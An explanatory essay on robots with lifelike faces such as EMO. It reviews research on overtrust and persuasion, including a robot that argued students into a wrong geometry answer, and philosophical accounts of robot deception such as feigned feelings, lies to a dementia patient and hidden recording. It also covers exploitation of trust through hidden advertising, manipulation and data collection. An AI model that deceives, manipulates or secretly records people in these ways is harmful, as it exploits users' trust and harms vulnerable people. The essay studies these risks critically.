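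For anyone worried about EMO, the result is partly reassuring, because the men did not forgive the charming robot's errors. But those errors were interruptions, which are hard to miss. A wrong dose or a biased recommendation may go unnoticed for months. A robot used for fraud would also presumably be polite, which would give people less reason to distrust it.

People who notice a robot's errors don't always stay suspicious of it. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), researchers had robots make deliberate errors in bathing and feeding tasks. Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot fell when the errors began, but returned to its starting level while they continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Older adults showed no significant change in trust when the feeding robot made errors. This doesn't prove they were indifferent to the errors, but it is a concern given the hopes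 for robots in elder care.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence for overtrust comes from a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. For some participants, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While participants sat in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was lit up in red and pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

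All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it get lost. Thirteen is a small sample, but if fewer than about 79 percent of people would follow a robot after seeing it go wrong, the chance of all 13 doing so would be less than 5 percent.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports a total of 42 volunteers, including 16 who took part in variations of the experiment. In one variation, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the volunteers it had broken down. In another, it made obvious errors during the emergency and pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Only such obvious errors made people question its directions, and some still went toward the dark room.

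The researchers think that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In their earlier computer simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. But the volunteers may have had other reasons to follow it. The smoke was in the hallway by which they had entered, so they had some reason to try a different exit. They may also have trusted the university not to let its robot lead them into danger. These explanations are less convincing for the furniture-blocked room, but very few people faced that choice.

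The robot had a label, lights and two arms for pointing, but no face. Overtrust therefore does not require a lifelike mouth, and a sign with the right words may be enough to make a machine look like an expert in an emergency.

Research on the question has moved slowly in the decade since. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a follow-up by the same line of researchers, acknowledges that they left many factors unexplored and uses virtual reality because live evacuations are so hard to stage. In the announcement of a talk, University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Alan Wagner, a member of the original team, still held that people rely on robots "when they should not." *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust as one reason to build robots that keep out of people's way in an evacuation and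 leave the guiding to others.

### Children who gave the robots' answer

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room worked for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. On those rounds, his subjects went along with the group about a third of the time. Psychologists call this normative conformity, which means going along with a group to be accepted. In informational conformity, people go along because they think the others know better.

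In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with three small humanoid robots as the group. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people, or with the robots. The group gave a wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Adults made more mistakes when people gave wrong answers, but not when robots did.

The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at their school, about half of them alone and half with the robots. In the rounds where the robots answered wrongly, the children with them were right about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent for children who did the same rounds alone. When children with the robots answered wrongly, they gave the robots' answer 74 percent of the time. That is a share of wrong answers, not of children, and guessing would have produced about 50 percent because each round offered two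 wrong lines. Children with the robots therefore gave the robots' wrong answer in a bit under a fifth of these rounds.

Vollmer and colleagues rule out that the robots merely distracted the children, because the children did no worse on rounds where the robots answered correctly. They allow that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots, but they would still count this as pressure, since every robot has an owner and may pass on the owner's influence. They could not compare the robots with other children, because it is difficult to get a group of seven-year-olds to play their parts convincingly.

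The smoke and line experiments suggest that adults resist a robot when they can see the answer for themselves and follow it when they can't. This conclusion is tentative, because other studies did find adults conforming to robots. Vollmer and colleagues also suggest that adults might take a full-size robot more seriously than a small one.

### A wrong answer with good arguments

Teenagers fall between the two groups, and the most recent test of this kind used a robot with a more humanlike face. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) had 22 Swedish students, about 16 years old, solve a geometry problem with Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. The last step depended on a theorem they had recently learned, which states that one angle in a circle is twice another. Furhat insisted that it was four times as large and could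 give up to six arguments, from "I think it looks like" to a chain of false reasoning.

Every student had shown signs of knowing the correct solution, nearly all of them before the robot disagreed. Three gave in at once, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out. In total, 14 of the 22 students (64 percent) ended up with the wrong answer, though with so few students the true share could plausibly be from 43 to 80 percent.

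The students who resisted had rated themselves better at mathematics beforehand. Those who gave in after a debate used chatbots such as ChatGPT more often and had a stronger preference for humanlike robots. Both groups initially trusted the robot's mathematics equally. Right after the session, the students it had talked into a mistake trusted it more than before, and those who had resisted trusted it less. The gap had narrowed by the final questionnaire, about ten minutes later.

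This is a clear example of misplaced trust, but it doesn't show what the face contributed. The researchers kept Furhat's expressions restrained and its voice neutral, and they had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, a screen or a faceless machine. Some students may have agreed just to finish the session. An operator chose the robot's lines from a prepared list. The researchers meant this to imitate what could happen when a robot gets its facts from a language model, which can be fluent but wrong.

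### Robots that run on language models

Heron and Lau tested Misty II, a small robot that ran on a language model with no human operator. Participants worked with Misty on a detective game about a missing laboratory robot. They had to identify the thief among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions, then find the missing robot's location in technical logs that Misty could not read. One version of Misty mostly just answered questions. The other, responsive version encouraged people, spoke of what "we" could do and offered help when someone seemed frustrated.

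| Measure | Responsive robot | Neutral robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trust as experienced in the interaction (0–100) | 67 | 39 |
| Trust in its performance (0–100) | 77 | 59 |
| Share of the task solved correctly | 66% | 60% |

The difference in accuracy was well within what chance could produce, while trust was much higher with the responsive robot. This resembles the pattern in the illustration, with more trust and no more success. But people may have had good reason to trust the responsive robot more, since coders judged its guidance helpful in 84 percent of exchanges, against 68 percent for the neutral one. Heron and Lau did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice, so their result can't count as overtrust.

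The study is also a small pilot. Its main analysis covers only 24 of the 29 participants because the robot could not understand enough of what the other five said. When those five are included, the estimated advantage in experienced trust shrinks to about 7 points, with plausible values ranging from slightly below zero to 17. This suggests that the robot's appeal also depends on how well it recognizes speech.

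### Whether a more human look raises trust

These experiments mostly varied what robots did or said. Evidence on appearance alone is more limited and less consistent. A 2025 study from the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain, on a robot waiter called BellaBot that displays a cat's face on a screen, supported moderate human likeness. That finding may help restaurants, but BellaBot is very different from a silicone head that talks about medicine.

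Another hospitality study, *Customer perception of price fairness in human-robot interaction*, found that customers of a hotel bar preferred robot bartenders with a more human body. That finding concerns liking, and people can like a robot without believing what it says. *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* cites earlier studies in which a robot's facial expressions affected trust as well as warmth. But in the meta-analysis by Roesler and her colleagues, humanlike features mostly changed how people saw a robot.

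People may also judge a robot by a higher standard if it looks human. Futurism reported on research from Pennsylvania State University in which people found the same mistake more irritating from a humanlike robot than from a plain machine. Like the Pepper study, this suggests that people feel more goodwill toward a robot with a face at the start and more resentment later.

The EMO builders hope that good lip-sync will keep people's trust, but they also fear that such a face will win trust the robot doesn't deserve. Both the hope and the fear assume that the face affects trust independently of how good the robot is. If it does, the same face can help or harm a user, depending only on the robot's reliability and its owner's intentions.

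Nobody has tested this with EMO, but evidence from other robots seems to support the fear more than the hope. Pepper's politeness did not preserve people's trust once its advice stopped making sense, and Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, concluded that "reliability has to come first". Accurate lip movements would probably do no better. The experiment in which students argued with Furhat and the detective game give the fear some support, although neither isolated the effect of the face. The fear applies mainly to errors and motives that people can't detect, since they would then have no reason to question any trust that a pleasant face created.

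### Who might exploit a trusted face

Some of the exploitation that EMO's builders warn of has already happened with simpler machines and with faces on screens, but it is still conjecture for lifelike robot heads.

Yuhang Hu told Columbia Engineering that facial communication is a channel "still untapped" by robots, and advertisers may see it the same way. In 2018, Vollmer and colleagues asked whether people would follow a robot's recommendations more readily than ordinary advertising, but did not answer the question. Two years earlier, the Norwegian Consumer Council had reported in *#Toyfail* that My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, was pre-programmed to tell children how much it loved Disney films. The company behind its app had a commercial relationship with Disney. This was hidden advertising through a friendly face, although the report did not measure whether it sold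 anything.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used generated faces and voices to impersonate senior colleagues. The fraud relied on trusted faces but did not need a robot. A robot would have made it harder, because it has to be in the same place as the victim, whereas criminals can copy software for almost nothing and run it from another country.

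Unlike a video call, a physical robot can enter a building. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) had a remote-controlled robot ask passersby to let it into a locked student dormitory at Harvard. Of 16 people who were on their own, three let it in. When the robot carried cookies and posed as a delivery machine for an invented company, 16 of 21 did. The cover story made the difference, and the robot didn't need a face for it to work. The experiment shows that this deception works, but not that anyone outside research uses it.

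The operator of a humanlike robot can collect data through the cameras it needs for eye contact and the microphone it needs for conversation. People may tell the robot things that they would not type into a form. The Cayla doll, for example, sent children's speech to an American speech-recognition company, and strangers nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth. Germany's Federal Network Agency banned it in 2017 as a concealed listening device. Milford, Christensen and colleagues, who criticize the current "humanoid hype", list privacy and dignity along with trust among the concerns that the pursuit of humanlike robots challenges or overlooks. It is still a guess that people would reveal more to a more lifelike face than they did to Cayla's painted plastic one. An operator could test this by comparing recordings from two models, but would have no obvious reason to publish the result.

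## Whether a lifelike face deceives

A child talking to the Cayla doll could hardly have known that a company was receiving the recording. EMO's smile is in plain view, and the complaint is instead that it suggests a feeling nobody has found in the robot. Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception, partly because they hold different views of robots and partly because they define the word differently.

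### What deception requires

A car dealer who winds back an odometer wants the buyer to believe something false, the buyer believes it, and the dealer makes money from the mistake. With a robot, the intention, the false belief and the benefit can each be present without the others. EMO has no wishes about what anyone believes. Its builders wanted its smile to feel genuine, but a doll maker who paints a smile doesn't expect buyers to think the doll is happy. A company that profits from a robot's charm may not know what a particular owner believes about it.

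In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher defines a robot as deceptive when it gives a signal, such as a statement or a smile, in a way that breaks the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves some further purpose. The purpose can be the manufacturer's, so the robot needs no intentions. The signal needn't be false either. Danaher builds on work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who count it as deception when a speaker distracts someone with an irrelevant truth.

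Danaher recommends that someone charmed by a robot ask whose motives its signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters for a better-looking man and Roxane falls in love with a suitor who doesn't exist. If the robot works at a bank counter, its signals probably serve the bank's motives.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey focus on the person deceived. They hold that people can form false beliefs about a robot without anyone intending it, as Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*. They judge an illusion by its effects. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, cites their example of a puppeteer, whose illusion harms nobody. The Sharkeys object to robot nannies because the illusion may lure a child into a false relationship and lead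 parents to overestimate what the machine can do.

Wang and colleagues also cite two definitions of deception that lead to opposite conclusions about EMO. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper consider a robot deceptive only if its design explicitly misleads people into believing that it is a real human or animal. EMO has bluish skin, so it deceives hardly anyone in this sense. Andreas Matthias counts any suggestion of a mental or emotional capacity that the robot lacks, so EMO may deceive whenever it smiles. Since the answer can depend on the definition, it is more useful to ask what people come to believe about a robot and how those beliefs affect them.

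Coeckelbergh doubts that the word "deception" helps at all. He starts from the software designer Bruce Tognazzini's comparison of computer interfaces to stage magic. A magician pretends to have supernatural powers during the show but doesn't claim them outside the theater, and Tognazzini thought designers should be honest in the same way. Coeckelbergh finds the comparison attractive but thinks it makes the audience too passive. People who talk to a robot help create the performance, so they share responsibility for it with the designers. He would ask which performances are good, and for whom. Friendship with a robot might be acceptable for adults but not for young children.

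Coeckelbergh's account describes a willing adult well. It is less convincing for someone who doesn't know there is a performance, since she can hardly share responsibility for it. He also wants to judge performances without asking what is real, but that may not be possible. If a woman tells a robot her troubles because she thinks it worries about her, whether this is good for her depends partly on whether she is right.

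### Lies, false feelings and hidden abilities

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the misleading signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the outside world. A medical robot might exaggerate an illness to sell its owner a treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests an inner state or capacity that the robot lacks, such as affection.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on filming.

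Danaher thinks a robot's lies about the outside world should follow the same rules as a person's. He considers hidden state deception the gravest kind because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they bring duties of loyalty. Companies sell companion robots for this role, and people share their days with them. If such a robot secretly records its owner for somebody else, Danaher argues, it breaks a loyalty that the owner never expected from a shop's security camera.

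Danaher admits there is an irony in this. He thinks the special harm of betrayal is hard to explain unless the robot's friendly signals were genuine, so he has to defend those signals against the charge of deception. But his conclusion may not need that defense. A swindler who fakes a friendship to get at someone's savings never had any loyalty to break, and the victim still feels betrayed. The victim's trust was real, and that seems to be enough for betrayal. Someone can therefore agree with Danaher about hidden cameras and still think a robot's affection is fake.

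EMO's cameras are in its eyes, so its gaze shows roughly where they point. The microphone has no similar visible cue, and nothing in the face shows whether a recording is sent outside the room.

### The objection to lifelike faces

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, has written that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Spelled out, the objection to faces like EMO's runs as follows:

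1. A smile or a tender look signals a feeling.
2. The robot has no feelings, or none that anyone can establish.
3. People who see the signal come to believe in the feeling.
4. This belief wrongs or harms them.

The first premise doesn't apply to much of what EMO's face does. When the robot closes its lips for a B, the movement accurately signals that sound. At most, good lip movement suggests that the voice comes from the mouth when it comes from a loudspeaker, which is no worse than the illusion created by a ventriloquist's dummy.

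A smile is closer to what Turkle has in mind, but it doesn't always express a feeling. Danaher describes an argument by Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, who see emotional expressions mainly as a way for two parties to coordinate. People react to them automatically, without first forming a belief about the other's inner state. Passengers can take a flight attendant's smile as a sign that they may ask for water, but they learn little from it about his mood. If EMO smiles to signal that it is a patient's turn to speak, the smile misleads nobody. But the same smile in answer to "I missed you" suggests that the robot feels something.

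A robot can present itself as humanlike through words alone, without a lifelike face. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that asks someone to move by saying, "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." The framework classes this as deceptive because the robot presents itself as humanlike and does nothing to correct the impression.

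### Whether behavior is enough

Danaher challenges the second premise with a position he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to believe it does, at least when deciding how to treat it and what the relationship is worth. He treats behavior as evidence of caring, without claiming that caring consists only of behavior. His own partner can't look inside him to check his feelings for her, so she has to go by what he says and does.

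He then argues that no other evidence should override behavior. Biology shouldn't, because it would be arbitrary to take a dog's whimper seriously and dismiss a robot's equally consistent whimper merely because the robot isn't made of living tissue. Brain structure shouldn't either, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like everybody else, and nobody concludes that their affection is false.

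The behavior does have to be consistent and complete. Painted eyes are no evidence that a robot can see, but if its gaze followed its owner around the room and it described her clothes, that would be some evidence. A robot that professes affection and then acts against its owner's interests is a false friend. If it professes affection but does little of what friends do, Danaher would call the affection incomplete rather than fake.

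One difficulty is that people sometimes know how the behavior is produced, and that knowledge is evidence too. Someone who hears a player piano through a wall can reasonably believe that a pianist is playing, but not after she has seen the paper roll, even though the music is the same. EMO's builders are in a similar position, since they can explain its lip movements and its smile completely without mentioning affection. This objection is weaker for a robot that runs on a large language model, because even its makers only partly understand how it produces its answers.

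Danaher also says that when people are unsure to whom they owe duties, they should include too many rather than too few. That is a good reason not to kick a robot that might feel pain, but it gives little reason to tell a lonely man that the robot loves him, since he is the one who would be harmed if that were wrong.

Sparrow and Sparrow's *In the hands of machines?* (2006) objected to robots in elder care more than a decade before Danaher's paper. Like Danaher, Sparrow and Sparrow hold that real care shows itself in fitting behavior across a wide range of situations. But they think some of that behavior, such as taking someone's hand, makes sense only between creatures that share bodily limits and frailties. EMO would fail both Danaher's test and theirs, because its behavior is far too limited to be called complete and, as a head on a base, it can't take anyone's hand.

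### What people believe about the robot

The third premise is empirical, and there is some evidence for it. *EmoACT* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared an emotionally expressive robot with a basic version. They rated the expressive one as more able to feel pain, pleasure and joy, and it seemed more conscious to them. How likable and intelligent they found the robot depended more on other things, particularly the story. But a higher rating doesn't amount to a conviction, since a person who moves from "not at all" to "slightly" on a scale of feeling may still be sure that the robot would not mind being switched off.

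People can also respond to a robot as if it had feelings without believing that it does. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* uses the term "partial deception" for cases in which someone understands that a machine is not alive but still hesitates to hurt it or begins to care for it. The paper adds that people don't always choose this response and may not notice it.

It is doubtful that this counts as deception. In a well-known optical illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to a viewer who has measured them and has no false belief about them. Similarly, a man who feels sorry for a robot against his better judgment may have no false belief about it. The influence can still harm him if the robot's maker uses it to sell him a subscription. "Manipulation" describes that better than "deception", and it is also the word Hu and colleagues use in their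 warning.

People with dementia seem the most likely to form false beliefs about robots. Wang and colleagues looked for such beliefs in 26 studies, in which 558 people with dementia had met a robot. They could not determine which features of a robot deceive people. More than half of the 21 robots looked like animals, so the review provides little evidence about a silicone human face.

The review does show that much depends on what people say about the robot. Only seven studies reported how staff or researchers had introduced it. Four said plainly that it was a robot, two left the matter open, and in one a caregiver presented it much like a human baby. Thirteen studies described what people said later, while the robot was in use. In eight, the explanations were neutral or truthful, and in five somebody kept up the illusion, for instance by saying that the robot loved the person. (Some studies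 did both.) None of the 26 studies reported telling participants afterward what the robot was.

A patient's false belief about a robot may come as much from a nurse's kind remark as from the robot's face. Coeckelbergh's idea of a joint performance fits these cases well, except that the nurse is the one performing and the patient may not know it.

### Who is worse off

Sparrow and Sparrow think that giving older people robots as companions is "akin to deception" because the supposed benefits depend on people believing that robots are something they are not. In a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, they write that "failure to apprehend the world accurately is itself a (minor) moral failure". They also say that merely believing others care about her doesn't make a person better off, so a woman whose robot makes her feel loved is worse off than she thinks, even if she is cheerful.

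Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a pleasant false belief can be bad for someone who never finds out. Sparrow and Sparrow have another argument that doesn't depend on the answer. In many care homes, residents get much of their human contact from the people who wash them or clean their rooms. Staff accounted for 75 to 80 percent of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities at the time, so Sparrow and Sparrow expected managers to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intended. Residents would then lose conversation and the small recognition that comes when another person takes their wishes seriously, for example about where a chair should go.

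That harm would occur even if every resident knew exactly what the robot was. A home that added a robot and kept all its staff would avoid it, although Sparrow and Sparrow thought homes were unlikely to do this.

Defenders of social robots can reply, as Clark and Fischer do in comparing them to puppets, that users know what they are dealing with and play along, though young children may not. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) discusses the use of the small robot Nao with autistic children and argues that superficial state deception is generally less worrying than hidden state deception, because the superficial kind tends to make people overcautious. But over many meetings, a child may come to believe he is forming a relationship with the robot when it is incapable of one.

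Another reply is that the good an illusion does can justify it. Caregivers already reason this way. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife, who had dementia, became upset whenever he said goodbye. He started telling her he was going shopping, and she was calmer because she expected him back soon. One scheme they cite ranks such methods from distraction to outright lies, and allows lies only as a last resort to protect the person from harm. It would be hard to justify a robot that acts affectionately with everyone all day under that rule.

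People may benefit from a robot without believing it is alive. All four studies that introduced the robot as a robot still reported benefits, such as less agitation or more communication. But they had only 24 participants in total, and in two of them somebody also spoke as if the robot were alive, so they are only weak evidence against the assumption that the comfort would vanish if people were told the truth. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same robot with different introductions.

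### EMO's denial and EMO's song

In the lip tests, EMO spoke a line saying it was designed "not to feel or be conscious". But in a song from *hello world_*, an AI-generated album that Creative Machines Lab released under EMO's name, it sings "I just wanna feel" and "Why won't you believe me?"

Taken literally, the two texts partly agree, since someone who longs to feel presumably doesn't feel yet. But longing is also an inner state, so the song contradicts the test passage on that point. Neither text is evidence about EMO, because the robot voices whatever text its operators supply and would voice a declaration of love in Korean if they supplied one. The denial is true as far as anyone can tell, but EMO would have voiced it just as smoothly if it were false. Even by Danaher's standard, EMO's behavior is too inconsistent to support a belief in its feelings, since it voices a denial of all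 feeling in one video and a plea to feel in another.

The first-person wording of EMO's denial may also undermine it. The 2026 framework for anthropomorphic deception treats first-person language as a claim to be an agent, and gives the example of a Pepper robot that welcomed people to "my study". By that measure, "my design" and "my purpose" suggest that EMO is an agent, even though the passage says it feels nothing.

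Whether any of this misleads people depends greatly on the setting. In the test, viewers were comparing lip movements and had no reason to care whether the words were true. Listeners to the album know that the speaker in a song is invented, and they don't take the lyrics literally. But if a care home put EMO beside the bed of a woman with dementia and had it sing her the same song every evening, she could hear "Why won't you believe me?" as a plea to her. If she lay awake trying to comfort the robot, the song would have harmed her, even with the same words and lip movements. The Sharkeys would object to the effect on her. Coeckelbergh would also ask who had staged the performance for someone who couldn't recognize it as one.

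The lab's description of the album is a separate matter because it is outside the performance. On its web page, the lab writes that a robot "composes a song and sings it", and that EMO sings about "its experiences as a new robot". Hu and colleagues credit the song in their paper to Suno, a service that generates music with AI. The lip system they describe does not compose songs or remember experiences. The lab does label the album AI-generated, and most readers will take the rest as playful. Still, Tognazzini's honest magician would not keep pretending outside the performance. If a reader comes away thinking that the head wrote songs about its life, the lab's description will have misled him far more than the face did.

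### What the public accepts

Researchers have only recently asked the public about Danaher's categories. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people recruited online each read one of three short stories. In the story about the outside world, a home-care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband will be home soon. In the story about a hidden ability, a cleaning robot in a vacation rental secretly films a guest. In the story about a false inner state, a robot in a home goods store helps carry a couch and says it will be sore tomorrow, so its co-worker Anita tells it to stop and asks somebody else to take over.

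| Story | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| Pretended soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

Participants condemned the secret filming most, in line with Danaher's ranking. They gave less support to his view that a robot showing an inner state it lacks is mostly not deception. Only 22 percent said the robot that claimed to have a sore back was not deceptive, while the others said it was or were unsure.

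People found the lie to Maria and the pretended soreness about equally deceptive, but their approval of the lie was 62 points higher. They seem to have judged the purpose and the result as well as the honesty. Most could think of a justification for the lie, usually that it spared Maria pain. Ten people said nothing could justify it, compared with 38 for the pretended soreness. Opinions about the lie still varied widely around a modest average approval.

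Participants also blamed different parties. After reading about the filming, 111 of 161 people said that the owner or manager of the rental had also been deceptive. After reading about the soreness, about three quarters named nobody besides the robot, and only 21 of 166 named a programmer or maker. A robot that talks about its feelings may draw blame away from the people who made it talk that way, which would suit a manufacturer wanting to influence customers this way.

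The survey has serious limits, most of which Rosero and colleagues acknowledge. Participants read about robots and never met one. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, and the stories differ in many other ways. Secret filming in someone's lodgings would be offensive even without a robot, and the robot's pretended soreness left another worker carrying the couch. Participants also read in the third story that the robot could not have feelings. The survey therefore measures how informed onlookers judge a deception, not whether a person in Anita's place would fall for it.

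There is at least a real case of hidden recording. Rosero and colleagues recount a report by MIT Technology Review that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had captured images of people in their homes, including someone on the toilet. Contractors labeled the images for use as training data, and some ended up on social media. The manufacturer said the people had agreed to the recording. The Roomba has no face, so hidden recording, the gravest kind of deception on Danaher's list, doesn't require one.

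*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) examines visible deception, using a robot that imitates a street vendor's routine of holding out a cone and pulling it away when the customer reaches for it. People found the robot's trick handovers more enjoyable and engaging than ordinary ones, but they rated the robot as less reliable, less ethical and less benevolent, and felt less safe with it. That loss of trust may be acceptable at a fair, but hardly in a robot that hands out medicine. The experiment tested a hand movement, so it is only a rough guide to deceptive smiles.

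Professional caregivers in the study *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* objected to the idea of giving a Pepper robot the voice of a resident's loved one. They called this fake and deceptive and said that Pepper should remain true to itself. They raised no such concern about the other technologies they discussed.

### Is it a robot, and does it care?

The caregivers worried that a resident might mistake the voice for her daughter's. That would be an error about identity, as would mistaking a robot for a human being. Turkle's objection concerns inner states, and a person can be wrong about a machine's inner states even when she knows she is talking to a machine.

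A person can hold either belief without the other. An android receptionist that never mentions feelings might pass for human for a minute without leading anyone to think it was fond of them. Anita knew that her co-worker was a robot, but she still took the couch from it because she was worried about its condition. A label reading "robot" would not have changed her mind, since she already knew that; somebody would have had to tell her that the robot couldn't get sore.

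EMO's bluish skin has the same limitation. The test passage does address feelings, but people might stop believing it after the robot has smiled at them for a month.

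## Emotional attachment to machines with faces

People can grow attached to a robot without believing anything false about it. Psychologists use "attachment" for bonds like the one between a small child and a parent. Someone attached to another person seeks their company, turns to them for comfort and suffers when they are gone. Researchers can look for the same signs in people who live with a machine.

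Liking a machine is weaker than being attached to it. A hotel guest may enjoy chatting with a robot receptionist and never think of it again. Habit is harder to tell from attachment, because a man who says good morning to his kitchen speaker every day behaves much like someone who is fond of it. The difference may only show when the speaker breaks. If he is content with an identical new one, he probably had a habit, but if he wants the old one repaired, he was probably attached to it. He does not have to think the speaker is a person in either case.

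Attachment can be harmless or even beneficial, so it helps to measure dependence separately. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, defined emotional dependence as feeling a need for a chatbot and distress when apart from it. They also measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that harms someone's health or social life. By these definitions, a widow who looks forward to her robot's greeting isn't necessarily dependent on it, but her use is problematic if she keeps canceling lunch with her sister to stay home with the robot.

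### Scheutz's case against one-sided bonds

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz made an early and influential case that such bonds are dangerous. Scheutz (2011), in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, called them unidirectional because the person feels something for the robot and the robot feels nothing in return. His argument runs roughly as follows:

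1. A robot that moves by itself and learns from experience seems to decide what to do, so people credit it with some agency.
2. Human social emotions evolved among partners who had them too, and a robot's behavior can set them off.
3. With repeated personal contact, these emotions can grow into attachment.
4. The robot has no such emotions, so nothing in it restrains anyone who wants to exploit the attachment.

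Scheutz was thinking of quite simple machines, and his one-page summary of the argument mentions the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog Aibo. Some Roomba owners named their machines and tidied up to make their work easier, though a Roomba can't distinguish its owner from furniture. If such simple behavior can start a bond, a talking face is hardly necessary, though it may well make the bond form faster.

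None of the four steps requires a mistake about what the robot is, so knowing the truth may not prevent a bond. Roomba owners, for example, know they have bought a vacuum cleaner. Children's reactions to two research robots also suggest this. Catholic World Report's *The “dark heart” of human-robot companionship* recounts how Sherry Turkle and her colleagues at MIT introduced some sixty children aged 6 to 13 to Kismet, a robot that made eye contact and showed moods on its face, and Cog, which looked at people and copied their arm movements. Turkle later wrote that the researchers showed children how Cog worked, and that this did little to change how they related to it. The study was observational and the meetings were short, so it shows that children readily respond to such robots, but not that they became attached.

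To show how someone could exploit an owner's bond with a personal robot, Scheutz imagines a hacker who takes control of the robot and has it recommend products. Between people, he writes, empathy and guilt would normally prevent this, but the robot will not feel bad about it. The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because romance swindlers overcome their guilt, and the hacker in his example is a human who presumably has a conscience. The robot's lack of guilt seems less worrying than the fact that the hacker never has to face the victim and could run the same trick through thousands of robots at once.

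Scheutz considered making robots constantly remind people that they are machines without feelings, like the warnings on cigarette packs, but doubted that this would be enough. He also proposed building robots with emotional processes of their own, so that they could eventually have feelings about themselves and others. A robot with such feelings could suffer when its owner lost interest in it, while a failed attempt would only make the robot better at seeming to care. A robot with feelings might also be loyal to the company that designed them rather than to its owner.

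Eleven years after the chapter, Scheutz and three colleagues took a milder view. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) weighed the benefits of attachment against its risks and recommended rethinking people's relationships with social robots to keep as much of the benefit as possible. The mildest risk it lists is that attached owners make poor use of their robots. An owner who does the vacuuming to give the Roomba a rest would be an example.

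### Puppies and teddy bears

Hod Lipson's comparison with puppies and teddy bears suggests that attachment to something is fairly safe as long as nobody mistakes it for a human. But puppies and teddy bears are safe for different reasons. A puppy responds to its owner and, most people would say, returns the affection. It also needs walks, which take the owner out among other people. A teddy bear doesn't return affection, but it also makes no demands and never talks.

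A conversational robot responds even more fully than a dog, but as far as anyone can tell, it feels no more than the bear does. Knowing that it's a machine doesn't stop people from grieving for it either. When Sony stopped repairing its early Aibo robot dogs, some Japanese owners held Buddhist funerals for them, though nobody could have mistaken them for people or real dogs.

Companies can exploit people's love for their pets too. Literary Hub's *on what emotional attachment to robots might mean for the future* points out that sellers of grain-free pet food profit from owners who love their dogs and don't know the food's dangers. But a pet food company can't use the dog itself to sell a more expensive brand. The maker of a connected robot can change what it says after its owner has come to love it, or switch it off. Lipson's comparison leaves out this difference, which would remain even if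 every robot had bright blue skin.

### Paro in dementia care

The best evidence on robots as company for vulnerable people comes from randomized trials of Paro, a robotic baby seal. Researchers have rarely tested other social robots this way. Paro has sensors under its artificial fur, moves its head and tail, recognizes voices and sounds like a real seal. It has an animal's face and can't hold a conversation, so it is very different from EMO.

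The largest of these trials included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. For ten weeks, some residents spent 15 minutes three times a week with Paro, others spent the same time with a Paro whose robotic functions were turned off, and a third group received only their usual care. Compared with usual care, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation in video ratings, although a standard questionnaire showed no difference in agitation. Compared with the switched-off seal, Paro was better only at getting residents to look at it and talk. The switched-off seal was in effect a toy, like Lipson's teddy bear, and it did about as well as the robot for mood.

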